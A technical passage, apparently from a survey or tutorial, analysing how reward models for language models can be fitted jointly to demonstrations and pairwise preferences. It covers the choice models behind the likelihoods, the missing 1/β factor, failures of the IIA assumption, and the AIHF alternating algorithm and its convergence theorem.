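The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues describes the model of choice that leads to each formula. The formula with π0 comes from the cost-based model already described for demonstrators. The formula without it comes from the random-utility model, in which a person perceives the reward of each option with a random error and picks whichever looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry, with no π0 in the formula. So one can justify Bradley-Terry without a uniform reference model, but only by modelling raters' behaviour differently from writers'.

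Ordinary reward modelling assumes that raters judge by reward alone. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues built on the closed form, makes the same assumption. The reference model appears in DPO's loss only because the loss expresses the reward through the policy.

Raters are unlikely to choose between whole responses as writers would. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is 20 tokens longer and the reference model gives each extra token a probability of about one half. The formula with π0 then gives odds of about a million to one in favour of the shorter response. It could fit a rater who is indifferent between the two only if the longer response had a reward about 14β higher.

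The choice of formula also changes the final policy. Suppose raters prefer the first of the three responses to either of the others 73% of the time, and are evenly split between the second and third. At β = 1, fitting the formula without π0 gives the reward (1, 0, 0) and the policy (0.731, 0.161, 0.108). Fitting the formula with π0 gives the reward (0.489, 0, 0.405), up to a constant, and the policy (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). In the second fit, the third response gets a higher reward than the second, although raters see no difference, because the reward has to offset the higher probability π0 gives the second. The policy multiplies this reward's exponential by π0, so π0 cancels out entirely.

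The same thing happened with demonstrations, where an unconstrained reward produced the SFT policy regardless of π0. It is less desirable here, because a reward that exactly offsets π0 defeats the purpose of the KL penalty.

### The missing factor of 1/β

Li and colleagues are also inconsistent about the temperature β. They divide the reward by β in their statement of the standard reward-model loss, in the optimal distribution from which they derive the comparison likelihood, and in the appendix that compares AIHF with the sequential pipeline. They omit β from AIHF's own comparison likelihood and the gradient in the algorithm. Zeng and colleagues include 1/β in their general formula but drop it when they set π0 to uniform, although a uniform π0 does not remove it.

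Including 1/β in the comparison formula rescales the learned reward, which matters because the policy also divides the reward by β. The earlier example of label noise left 1/β out, and a 57% majority among raters became a 95 to 5 split in the policy at β = 0.1. With 1/β included, the fitted reward gap is a tenth as large, and the policy splits 57 to 43, as the raters did. So the amplification of noise comes from leaving out 1/β as well as from the staging. The numerical examples Li and colleagues use to criticize the pipeline all set β = 1, where the two conventions agree.

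In a joint fit, the factor 1/β also sets how noisy raters are compared with writers. Suppose β = 0.1, π0 gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. Writers then produce the better response 73% of the time. Raters choose it 73% of the time if their formula includes 1/β, but only 52% of the time if it does not. Leaving out the factor therefore assumes that raters are noisier than writers, which may well be true but should be a deliberate assumption.

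### One formula for both kinds of data

Apart from these details, the derivation treats a demonstration and a comparison as the same kind of event. Someone faces a set of options C and chooses one of them, c:

$$P(c\mid C)=\frac{\pi_0(c\mid x)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}{\sum_{c'\in C}\pi_0(c'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,c')/\beta}}$$

If C contains every possible response, this is the demonstration likelihood. If C contains two, it is the comparison likelihood.

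The idea is older than AIHF. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used it to organise many kinds of feedback that people give robots. Someone who switches a robot off, for instance, is choosing between stopping it there and letting it finish its planned movement. In a comparison, the robot shows the person the options, while in a demonstration the options are implicit and the designer has to guess what they were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

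Their formula has no π0 for either demonstrations or preference pairs. They assume that the average reward of a person's choices is within some margin of the best possible. They then derive the formula by taking the most random behaviour that meets this condition, so a wider margin means noisier choices.

The size of the set of options a person chooses from determines what the choice can reveal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that the rug is bad but nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same path also shows that the goal is good, because the person could have gone elsewhere. Similarly, a model can learn about politeness from a polite demonstration, but not from a choice between two polite emails. When Jeon and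 colleagues let a simulated robot ask for whichever kind of feedback it expected to be most informative, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning the reward estimate.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) covers choice sets between the two extremes of a pair and all possible options. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person ranks K responses by choosing the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). In the running example, the ranking first, second, third has probability e/(e + 2) × 1/2, or about 29%. The model is the same as Bradley-Terry when K = 2, and the same as maximum-entropy IRL when a person makes a single choice from all possible trajectories.

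Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in known features and prove error bounds for each case. For comparisons, the error shrinks with the square root of their number. The bound for maximum-entropy IRL also grows in proportion to the number of possible trajectories, so with 10^510 possible responses it gives no useful guarantee. This bound may be very loose, and they suggest that splitting each demonstration into many pairs, with the demonstration as the winner of each, could improve it. The practical algorithms described earlier do something similar when they compare a demonstration with a response from the policy.

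If raters only compare the first and second responses, the third response's reward doesn't affect the likelihood of the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which always taking the option with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons one collects. They address this by penalizing options that the data cover poorly, and they see the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a rough way of doing the same. Demonstrations can also help, because fitting them lowers the reward of whatever the policy would write instead, even if no one has compared it.

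The choice-set view also suggests a better reason for treating π0 differently in the two likelihoods. Writers consider only a few of the possible responses, and π0 can be thought of as a soft version of that set, giving plausible responses a large weight and gibberish almost none. A rater doesn't need such a weighting because the two options are already given. On this interpretation, π0 belongs only in the demonstration likelihood, which is how AIHF uses it in practice. But adopting this interpretation means giving up the derivation by IIA.

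### Near-duplicate responses

IIA fails when some options are nearly the same. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that guesses a person's favourite pet, where half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", half choose "dog". If "feline" is added, half should still choose "dog", because "feline" means the same as "cat", and the other half should split between "cat" and "feline". But IIA requires the ratio of "dog" to "cat" to stay at one to one, so if all three words have equal rewards, the predicted share for "dog" falls from a half to a third.

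*LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behaviour, describes the same problem with paths. For two equally good paths, one leading left and one leading right, the exponential model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right that hardly differ from the existing one lowers the probability of going left to 0.25.

Language is full of near-duplicates, since one can phrase almost any reply in thousands of ways. A reference model can absorb part of the problem. Suppose π0 gives "dog" one half and "cat" and "feline" a quarter each, and all three have the same reward. The probability of "dog" then depends on where one puts π0:

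| | "dog" from all three | "dog" against "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| People, as Xu and colleagues describe them | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| π0 in both likelihoods (the derivation by IIA) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| π0 in neither (Jeon and colleagues) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| π0 for demonstrations only (AIHF in practice) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the last version matches people in both columns, and it violates IIA, so the practical version of AIHF is better than the argument that led to it.

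It still assumes that the reference model divides probability among synonyms as people do. If π0 gave "cat" probability 0.4 and "feline" 0.1, but people wrote the two equally often, the demonstrations would imply a reward for "feline" that is β log 4 higher than for "cat". Preferences from raters who consider the words equivalent would imply no difference, so a joint fit would give a difference between 0 and β log 4.

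A joint estimate needs some way to connect choices between two responses with choices among all possible responses, and the usual defense of RLHF does not justify using IIA for this. That defense is that near-duplicates matter little when raters compare only two responses at a time, because there is no third option to interfere. Xu and colleagues themselves say that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the standard pipeline. This is a reasonable defense of Bradley-Terry for pairs, but it does not extend to a joint estimate, because standard RLHF never fits the same reward to both pairs and demonstrations.

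Queries with more than two answers can produce a reward that contradicts the majority of raters. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. If a large majority of raters prefer the informative answers, a reward learned from pairs correctly favours GPT-4. But if each query has one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the learned reward can favour GPT-3.5 despite the same majority. Suppose 70% of raters want an informative answer and divide evenly among the three. Each informative answer then gets about 23% of the choices and the concise one gets 30%, so the learned reward ranks the concise answer highest. By this arithmetic, the reversal occurs whenever the majority is below 75%.

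The InstructGPT team split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking instead gives an estimate with lower variance in large samples. In their simulations with four and nine options, the whole-ranking estimate was more accurate, and its advantage was larger with nine. But the proof assumes that the Plackett-Luce model is true, including IIA. If the raters in the Oppenheimer example ranked all four answers, splitting the rankings into pairs would recover the 70% preference. The whole-ranking estimate would get the direction right but put the preference at about 80%, because it counts three similar answers as three separate pieces of evidence. Pairs are probably the safer choice when the data contain many paraphrases.

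One can also change the model of choice. *LESS is More* proposes a version of the exponential model that accounts for how similar the options are, and reports more accurate inferences in simulations where the true reward is known. Applying this to text would require deciding which responses count as similar. Xu and colleagues describe models that average over different types of people, such as dog lovers and cat lovers. These models need not satisfy IIA, but they have a separate reward for each type of person instead of one for everybody.

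### Raters who disagree in a circle

Any formula that gives each response a single score makes preferences transitive, so if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C. Bradley-Terry also requires the log-odds to add, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Including π0 doesn't change this, because each response still has a single score, r/β + log π0 instead of r/β.

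Zeng and colleagues show how a group can break the rule even when each of its members obeys it. Three raters rank three answers as follows:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y3 | y1 | y2 |
| 2 | y2 | y3 | y1 |
| 3 | y1 | y2 | y3 |

Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. To match these majorities, a reward would have to satisfy r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1), which is impossible. If each pair appears equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, but the true figure is 67%.

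One remedy is to fit the reward to a single rater, whose preferences are transitive. Zeng and colleagues object that this discards the other raters' data. They prefer Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward. Developers first train a model to predict which of any two responses raters will prefer. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, apart from a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The tutorial cites an experiment on summarisation in which a model trained this way won about 60% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. The optimisation is harder, though, because the policy has to compete with an opponent that is also improving.

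In the three-rater example the gain is small. With no penalty, the best policy chooses each answer with probability 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, which leaves the policy at π0. The two policies are the same if π0 is uniform, and they differ more when π0 strongly favours one answer.

A more basic drawback of Nash learning for a joint estimate is that it has no reward for the demonstrations to help estimate. Demonstrations also don't produce cycles. If each of the three raters wrote out their favourite answer, each answer would appear once, and a reward could fit those proportions exactly. The raters would still disagree, but their disagreement would look like ordinary variety in how people write.

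The cycle is a constructed example, so it isn't evidence of how often real raters disagree in this way. The disagreement among InstructGPT's contractors could include cycles, but it could equally come from random error around a shared ranking. A cycle cannot appear in the many preference datasets that have only one pair per prompt. Any harm would come from generalisation, when a reward model has to reconcile similar prompts where different raters decided the label.

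## Adding the two likelihoods into one objective

Once a single reward gives a probability to both demonstrations and comparisons, one can fit it to both by adding the log-likelihoods. Li and colleagues write the AIHF objective as an optimisation on two levels:

$$\max_{\phi}\ w_1\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log\pi_{r_\phi}(y\mid x)\big]}_{L_1}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]}_{L_2}$$

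$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi_{r_\phi}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]$$

L1 measures how well the optimal policy fits the demonstrations, and L2 measures how well the reward fits the comparisons. The constraint requires the policy to be optimal for the reward, so both terms depend on the reward. Without the constraint, L1 would be the ordinary SFT objective, which does not involve the reward.

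In the earlier three-response example, the reward is (1, 0, 0), β = 1 and the policy is (0.731, 0.161, 0.108). A demonstration of the second response gives the gradient (−0.731, 0.839, −0.108). If a rater also prefers the second response to the first, the comparison adds (−0.731, 0.731, 0), so both terms raise the second response's reward and lower the first's. If the rater prefers the first, the comparison adds only (0.269, −0.269, 0), because the current reward already predicts that choice. At w1 = 1 the total is then (−0.462, 0.570, −0.108), which still raises the second response's reward and lowers the first's.

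Setting w1 = 0 recovers most of the sequential pipeline. L2 doesn't depend on the policy, so developers can fit the reward first and then solve the lower level once, as in the reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages of RLHF. The demonstrations then matter only if developers use an SFT model as π0. When w1 is positive, the two levels can no longer be solved separately, because L1 depends on the optimal policy, which changes with the reward. Zeng and colleagues give each term its own weight in their tutorial, but only the ratio of the weights affects which reward is best.

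### What the sum assumes

Adding the two log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. The product is the correct probability of the whole dataset if the same reward underlies both kinds of data, the recorded choices are independent given that reward, and the noise in each source is known.

AIHF's larger experiments give reason to doubt the assumption of one reward. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were written by an OpenAI chat model. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged other models' answers on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. One model's writing habits may not match another model's standards for judging. Suppose writers choose the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, while raters prefer the longer one 80% of the time. With equal amounts of data, a uniform π0 and β = 1, the joint fit gives both answers the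 same reward and predicts 50% for each source. More data of the same kind will make this estimate more precise, but it will still match neither the writers nor the raters. Developers can check for this problem by also fitting each source separately. If the separate fits predict held-out data much better than the joint fit, the sources probably don't share a reward.

Preference pairs are not independent when one judgement enters the dataset many times. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but the eight pairs of adjacent responses imply the other 28. Counting all 36 as separate evidence overstates how much the rater revealed and, in a joint fit, shifts the result towards the preference data.

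Reusing the demonstrations can also leave the reward model with little to learn from L1 about what makes a response good. The formula for L1 treats π0 as fixed in advance, but in AIHF's larger experiments π0 had already been through SFT on UltraChat, the same source as the demonstrations. If SFT had matched the demonstrations perfectly, π0 would already produce them in the right proportions, so the reward that best explains them would be flat. L1 would then mostly hold the policy near π0, like a second KL penalty. In practice SFT never matches the demonstrations perfectly, so some signal remains.

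*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations and a user study in which overestimating people's reliability made the learned reward much worse. Fitting a separate temperature, or noise level, to each type of feedback helped, even when people had systematic biases. Only the ratio of the two temperatures affects a joint fit.

### The weight on demonstrations

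L1 and L2 are averages, so adding them with equal weight would give both datasets the same influence whatever their sizes. The log-probability of all the data is |D|L1 + |P|L2, where |D| is the number of demonstrations and |P| the number of pairs. Dividing by |P| gives

$$w_1=\frac{|D|}{|P|}$$

Li and colleagues say that w1 reflects the relative size of the datasets, and they use the count-weighted sum in their theoretical analysis. Their larger experiments had 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 pairs, which implies a weight of about 3.4. However, the weights they report trying, for a version without a separate reward model, were 0.01 or less. Their algorithm draws one demonstration and one pair at each step, so w1 has to account for the difference in dataset size. Drawing examples at random from the pooled datasets would account for it automatically.

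Because of the missing factor of 1/β in the demonstration gradient, a nominal weight of 3.4 acts like 0.34 at β = 0.1.

Weighting by count only makes sure that each example counts once. The likelihoods already account for the difference in how much information a demonstration and a comparison provide. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit. A demonstration picks one response out of 10^510, which could in principle provide about 1,700 bits, though much of that would concern wording that nobody cares about.

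The weight |D|/|P| depends partly on how examples are counted. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and Li and colleagues used roughly one pair per prompt. Using all six possible pairs would give about 384,000 comparisons and cut the implied weight from 3.4 to 0.54, even though the responses and GPT-4's ratings of them would be the same. The ratio is therefore a sensible starting point rather than a fixed value.

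If the assumptions hold, any positive weight leads to the right reward given enough data, and the count-based weight does so with the least random error. If the sources conflict, the weight determines which of them prevails, and more data won't make the choice of weight less important. Someone who suspects that the demonstrations are near-copies of one another could reasonably multiply their weight by 0.1, which treats ten demonstrations as one.

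However, changing a weight is not equivalent to changing a temperature. With demonstrations alone, doubling the weight w1 does not change the fitted reward, but doubling the temperature β doubles the reward.

### What the data can determine

In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) call inverse RL ill-posed because several rewards can explain the same behaviour. Pooling demonstrations and preference pairs removes only part of this ambiguity. Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither likelihood, so no amount of data can determine the offset. Li and colleagues therefore set the reward of one reference response by hand, as do Zeng and colleagues. The offset matters only when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to find the questions on which a model does worst.

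Rewards for single tokens are even more ambiguous. Suppose "Dear Professor" earns a total of 1 and "Dear Prof" earns 0. One reward function could give 1 to "Professor" and 0 to both "Dear" and "Prof". Another could give 1 to "Dear", 0 to "Professor" and −1 to "Prof". Both functions produce the same totals, so without discounting they also produce the same demonstration and preference likelihoods. Only a prior or the reward model's architecture can favour one function over the other.

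Comparisons alone also determine the reward difference between two responses only if a chain of compared pairs connects them. If raters compare A with B and B with C, the two differences add up to the difference between A and C. But suppose raters compare only A with B and C with D, preferring A to B and C to D 73% of the time. The rewards (1, 0, 1, 0) and (101, 100, 1, 0) for A, B, C and D fit these choices equally well, yet under the second set the policy would almost never produce C or D.

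Demonstrations can close this gap because Z(x) includes all four responses. Suppose π0 is uniform, β = 1, and writers produce A or B 80% of the time, with the same proportions within each group as the raters' choices. The first group's rewards must then be log 4, or about 1.39, higher than the second group's, and the joint estimate is (2.39, 1.39, 1, 0). Closing the gap is probably the clearest theoretical benefit of pooling the data.

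This benefit is harder to get from real datasets. A chain also needs some disagreement, because if A beats B every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their rewards grows, so there is no finite best estimate. Li and colleagues state that the joint estimate is unique once a reference value is set. That holds if, for example, every response appears at least once among the demonstrations, which is impossible with 10^510 responses. A prompt with a single demonstration, or a single pair with one label, gives no finite estimate for an unrestricted reward.

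Many prompts do not have both kinds of data. With one demonstration per prompt, at least 147,000 of the 208,000 demonstrations in the larger experiments had no preference pair for the same prompt. If the reward could be any function, the joint objective would split into a separate problem for each prompt, and a demonstration for one prompt could not improve the reward for another. The neural network connects these problems by using the same parameters for every prompt. The gain from pooling such datasets therefore depends on how well the network generalises between prompts, which the likelihood does not guarantee.

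### Other ways to combine the evidence

The Bayesian methods from robotics are close relatives of the AIHF objective. They multiply a prior by both likelihoods:

$$p(r\mid D,P)\ \propto\ p(r)\prod_{D}\pi_r(y\mid x)\prod_{P}P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is log p(r) + |D|L1 + |P|L2. The most probable reward is therefore the joint estimate with the count-based weight, apart from the influence of the prior.

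Palan and colleagues, like Bıyık and colleagues, keep the whole distribution over rewards, which shows how uncertain the reward still is, so a robot can ask about what remains unclear. Palan and colleagues also used the demonstrations to generate the questions, and in simulations their method learned much more efficiently than one that only asked for preferences. Li and colleagues object that asking new questions during training is expensive. AIHF doesn't need to ask them, but it also doesn't measure how uncertain the reward is.

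In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024) try to recover some of it for language models. Their method, AVA, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward after each token. When it trains on demonstrations, one term raises the probability of the demonstrated tokens, exactly as SFT does. Another keeps the predicted rewards near a prior, and a third makes them consistent with the values that the policy assigns to successive tokens. The last two terms select among token-level rewards that fit the data equally well.

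AVA has one objective for demonstrations and another for preference pairs, and uses whichever suits the dataset. Cai and colleagues did not try adding the two objectives, though it would be easy. They trained separate reward models on each kind of data, so the results can be compared. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which a reward model built on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, scored the preferred response higher.

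| Objective | Training data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Pairs | 70.02 | 69.39 | 59.27 |
| AVA | Pairs | 70.27 | 72.37 | 61.79 |
| AVA | Preferred responses only | 70.54 | 69.75 | 62.06 |

The last row may contain a copying error. Its three numbers also appear in the paper for a variant that still used the rejected responses, and the two variants match on two of the three results with a second base model, which seems more likely to be a mistake than a coincidence. If the numbers are correct, the result is remarkable, because a model trained without rejected responses beat Bradley-Terry on all three datasets and slightly beat AVA trained on pairs on two of them, though it was clearly worse than the latter on helpfulness.

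The gains from AVA also nearly disappeared after reinforcement learning. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with the AVA and Bradley-Terry rewards learned from pairs, the two models tied in 82% of harmlessness comparisons and 97% of helpfulness comparisons. On summaries, the AVA model won 18.5% of comparisons and lost 15.2%.

The sum can have more than two terms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes six types of feedback, including ratings and corrections, in the choice-set form of Jeon and colleagues. But a demonstration in this form is a choice from all possible behaviours, so the problem with Z(x) remains.

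Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid it by ranking only behaviour that somebody has actually observed. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, places good demonstrations above the agent's own attempts and failed demonstrations below them. It can also use rankings among the demonstrations. For each item i in a ranking j, it applies

$$P_i=\frac{e^{b_jR(i)}}{e^{b_jR(i)}+\sum_{k\text{ below }i}e^{b_jR(k)}}$$

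where R is the total reward and b_j is the reliability of that source, the inverse of a temperature. A preference pair gives Bradley-Terry again. LEOPARD minimises the sum of −log P_i plus a term that keeps the reward smooth. If any item scores no higher than one ranked below it, its P_i is at most one half and contributes at least log 2 to the loss. A total loss below log 2 therefore guarantees that the reward agrees with every ranking.

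The drawback is that P_i depends on how many attempts the agent happens to have made. With b_j = 1, a demonstration with reward 1 has a probability of 48% against three attempts with reward 0, but 8% against thirty. In AIHF's exact objective, by contrast, extra samples only make the estimate of the same average more accurate.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks with 16 random seeds each. It beat both a standard pipeline (inverse RL on the demonstrations, then fine-tuning on preferences) and an earlier method that combines the two sources. Brown and colleagues tried several training lengths for each of the other methods and reported the best result. But LEOPARD could use rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not, and they chose the amount of data based on LEOPARD's performance. The feedback was synthetic, and the simulated raters followed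 the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

The more useful test of pooling held the feedback budget roughly fixed and varied the mixture. Good demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant. Demonstrations plus preferences did best on Half Cheetah, and a mixture that included failed demonstrations did best on Cliff Walking. So combining sources was best on only two of the four tasks, although demonstrations plus preferences did consistently well. Brown and colleagues expect the method to carry over to language models but have not tested it there.

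One can also combine demonstrations and comparisons without assuming any formula for human choices. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) find all the rewards that make the demonstrator's behaviour nearly optimal and also nearly agree with every comparison. They wrote in May 2024 that nobody had explored combining the two kinds of data with maximum likelihood, and the first AIHF paper appeared the following month.

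This approach has no weight w1, but someone must decide how much error to tolerate in each source. A reward of zero everywhere also passes both tests. Kim, Zhang and colleagues suggest excluding it by requiring a minimum reward gap between the winner and the loser, when the feedback is detailed enough to justify one.

In simulations with ten states and two actions, adding comparisons to demonstrations reduced the error, and graded comparisons reduced it more than simple choices did. With comparisons alone, the method also learned faster than maximum-likelihood estimation under the Bradley-Terry model. But the simulated raters in that test always picked the better option, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model they would sometimes pick the worse one.

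The linear program has more trouble with noisy raters. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, maximum likelihood estimates a reward gap of about 0.4. In the linear program, choices in both directions imply only that the gap is no larger than the tolerated error. Because the program checks every comparison separately, a single careless label can force a developer to raise that tolerance for the whole dataset. With raters who agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, that would discard much of the information in the preference data.

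## Fitting the reward and the policy in alternation

Li and colleagues maximize the joint objective in small steps because nobody can solve it directly when the reward is a neural network. In a bilevel problem, the gradient of the outer objective normally includes a term for how the inner solution changes with the outer variables, and computing that term requires a matrix of second derivatives. Li and colleagues rule this out as too computationally demanding for language models. With 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 5 × 10^19 entries.

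The exact demonstration gradient avoids the matrix, provided that the policy stays close to optimal as the reward changes.

### One pass through the algorithm

Li and colleagues alternate between the two models. Each iteration k goes as follows:

1. Improve the policy on the current reward with PPO or another reinforcement learning method. Call the result π_{k+1}.
2. Draw a demonstration y from the dataset, and have π_{k+1} write its own response y′.
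3. Draw a preference pair (y_w, y_l) from the other dataset.
4. Form the combined gradient g_k and move the reward's parameters along it, φ_{k+1} = φ_k + ηg_k, where η is the step size.

With prompts left out of the notation, the combined gradient is

$$g_k=w_1\big(\nabla r(y)-\nabla r(y')\big)+\big(1-\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))\big)\big(\nabla r(y_w)-\nabla r(y_l)\big)$$

Take the three-response example again, with π0 = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), β = 1, w1 = 1 and a current reward of (1, 0, 0). A demonstrator writes the second response, and a rater also prefers it to the first. With an exact policy step, and averaging over everything the policy might write, the two gradients worked out earlier add up to (−1.462, 1.570, −0.108). A step size of 0.5 then produces this update:

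| | Reward | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0, 0) | (0.731, 0.161, 0.108) |
| After | (0.269, 0.785, −0.054) | (0.436, 0.438, 0.126) |

The second response goes from 16% to 44%, and the predicted probability of the rater's choice goes from 27% to 63%.

The real algorithm doesn't average over the policy's responses. It draws one, so the update depends on luck:

| Response the policy writes | Probability | Updated reward |
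|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | (0.13, 0.87, 0) |
| Second | 16% | (0.63, 0.37, 0) |
| Third | 11% | (0.63, 0.87, −0.50) |

If the policy generates the same response as the demonstrator, the demonstration part of the update is zero and only the preference pair changes the reward. The mean of the three outcomes is the exact update, so the noise averages out over many small steps.

Drawing new samples after each policy step matters most when the reward is too high for a response that no rater has compared. Suppose the reward were (1, 0, 3), and the 3 were a mistake. The optimal policy would write the third response 71% of the time, so each demonstration of another response would lower the third response's reward by 0.71 times the step size on average. The reference model writes the third response only 20% of the time, so samples from π0 would correct the mistake 3.5 times more slowly. In the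 sequential pipeline, the reward is frozen before the policy starts to favor the third response, so the mistake stays unless someone collects new comparisons.

### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues prove that the alternation converges. For K iterations with a step size proportional to 1/√K,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\log\pi_{k+1}-\log\pi_{r_k}\big\|_\infty=O(K^{-1/2}),\qquad \frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla L(\phi_k)\big\|^2=O(K^{-1/2})$$

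where L is the joint objective and the norm on the left is the largest difference over all partial texts and next tokens. The left-hand result means that the policy stays close to optimal for the current reward. The right-hand one means that the reward approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Since the rate applies to the squared gradient, halving the gradient itself may take sixteen times as many iterations.

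The proof follows the error e_k in the policy's soft values, the expected totals of reward minus KL penalty. A policy step shrinks this error by the discount factor γ, and a reward step moves the target by an amount proportional to η:

$$e_k\le\gamma\,e_{k-1}+c\,\eta$$

The error therefore settles at no more than cη/(1 − γ). A small η keeps the policy close to its target but limits how far the reward can move in K iterations. A step size proportional to 1/√K balances these two effects.

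A stationary point need not be a good estimate. With a neural reward, it could be a local maximum or a saddle point. The worked example has no stationary point, because no finite reward best fits its one demonstration and one label. A second exact step moves the reward to about (−0.14, 1.25, −0.12), and the second response's lead keeps growing. The gradient still shrinks towards zero, so the theorem holds.

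The theorem also has two stated assumptions, one of which is that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters. This is standard, and reasonable as long as the network's weights don't grow too large.

The other requirement is ergodicity. Roughly, under any policy, the process must be able to reach every state from every other, and the starting state must quickly stop affecting the probabilities of later states. A walking robot might come close to this, but text generation doesn't, because the state is the text so far, and a model that has written "Dear Professor" can't return to "Dear".

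This failure probably matters little, because the proof uses ergodicity only to show that a small change in the policy causes a small change in which states it visits.

For text, if two policies' next-token distributions never differ by more than ε in total variation (the largest gap in the probability they give to any set of tokens), their distributions over responses of at most T tokens differ by at most Tε.

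The policy step is a more serious problem. The algorithm uses PPO, but the proof replaces it with an exact formula. For every partial text, the new policy is π0 multiplied by the exponential of the previous policy's exact soft values, then rescaled. If a whole response counts as one action, as in most work on language models, this formula is the closed-form optimal policy, and computing it requires computing Z(x). So the theorem shows that alternation works when the policy problem can already be solved. It does not bound the error when a network falls short of the exact policy after a few hundred PPO updates. Zeng and colleagues, who used the same alternation in 2025 for demonstrations alone, run a finite number of policy updates because finding the optimal policy again for every reward would take too much computation. They expect training to remain stable if each policy step brings some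 improvement, which is a much weaker condition than the one in the AIHF proof.

The constants don't help either. One of them grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. For responses of a hundred tokens, that square root is about 10^255, so the bound on the gradient is uninformative until K reaches roughly 10^510. Others contain 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite at γ = 1, the natural choice for text. The theorem is useful as a check that the updates point in the right direction, but developers can't use it to decide how long to train.

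### A log-sigmoid in place of the exact gradient

In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues give a version of AIHF with a different reward update. Instead of taking one gradient step, it refits the reward in each round t by maximising

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{demo}},\,y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\log\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))\big]$$

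Each demonstration becomes the preferred response in an artificial preference pair, and the policy's own response becomes the rejected one. Existing code for training RLHF reward models can therefore be reused.

The plain difference r(y) − r(y′) is unbounded only while the policy stays fixed. The tutorial gives this lack of an upper bound as its reason for using the log-sigmoid. In the worked example, a fixed policy gives the same demonstration gradient, (−0.731, 0.839, −0.108), at every step, so the gap grows without limit at a constant rate. If the policy follows the reward, the gradient shrinks to (−0.436, 0.562, −0.126) after one update. The algorithm is then doing gradient ascent on a log-likelihood, which can't exceed zero. AIHF's single gradient steps therefore don't need the log-sigmoid, although a full refit against a fixed policy does need it or something like it.

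The substitute also estimates something else. Let p be the demonstrators' distribution and q the policy that wrote the losers. For any two responses a and b, the pair "a beats b" turns up with probability p(a)q(b), and "b beats a" with probability p(b)q(a). With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, the best fit to the demonstration term reproduces these proportions:

$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b)+p(b)\,q(a)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}+\text{constant}$$

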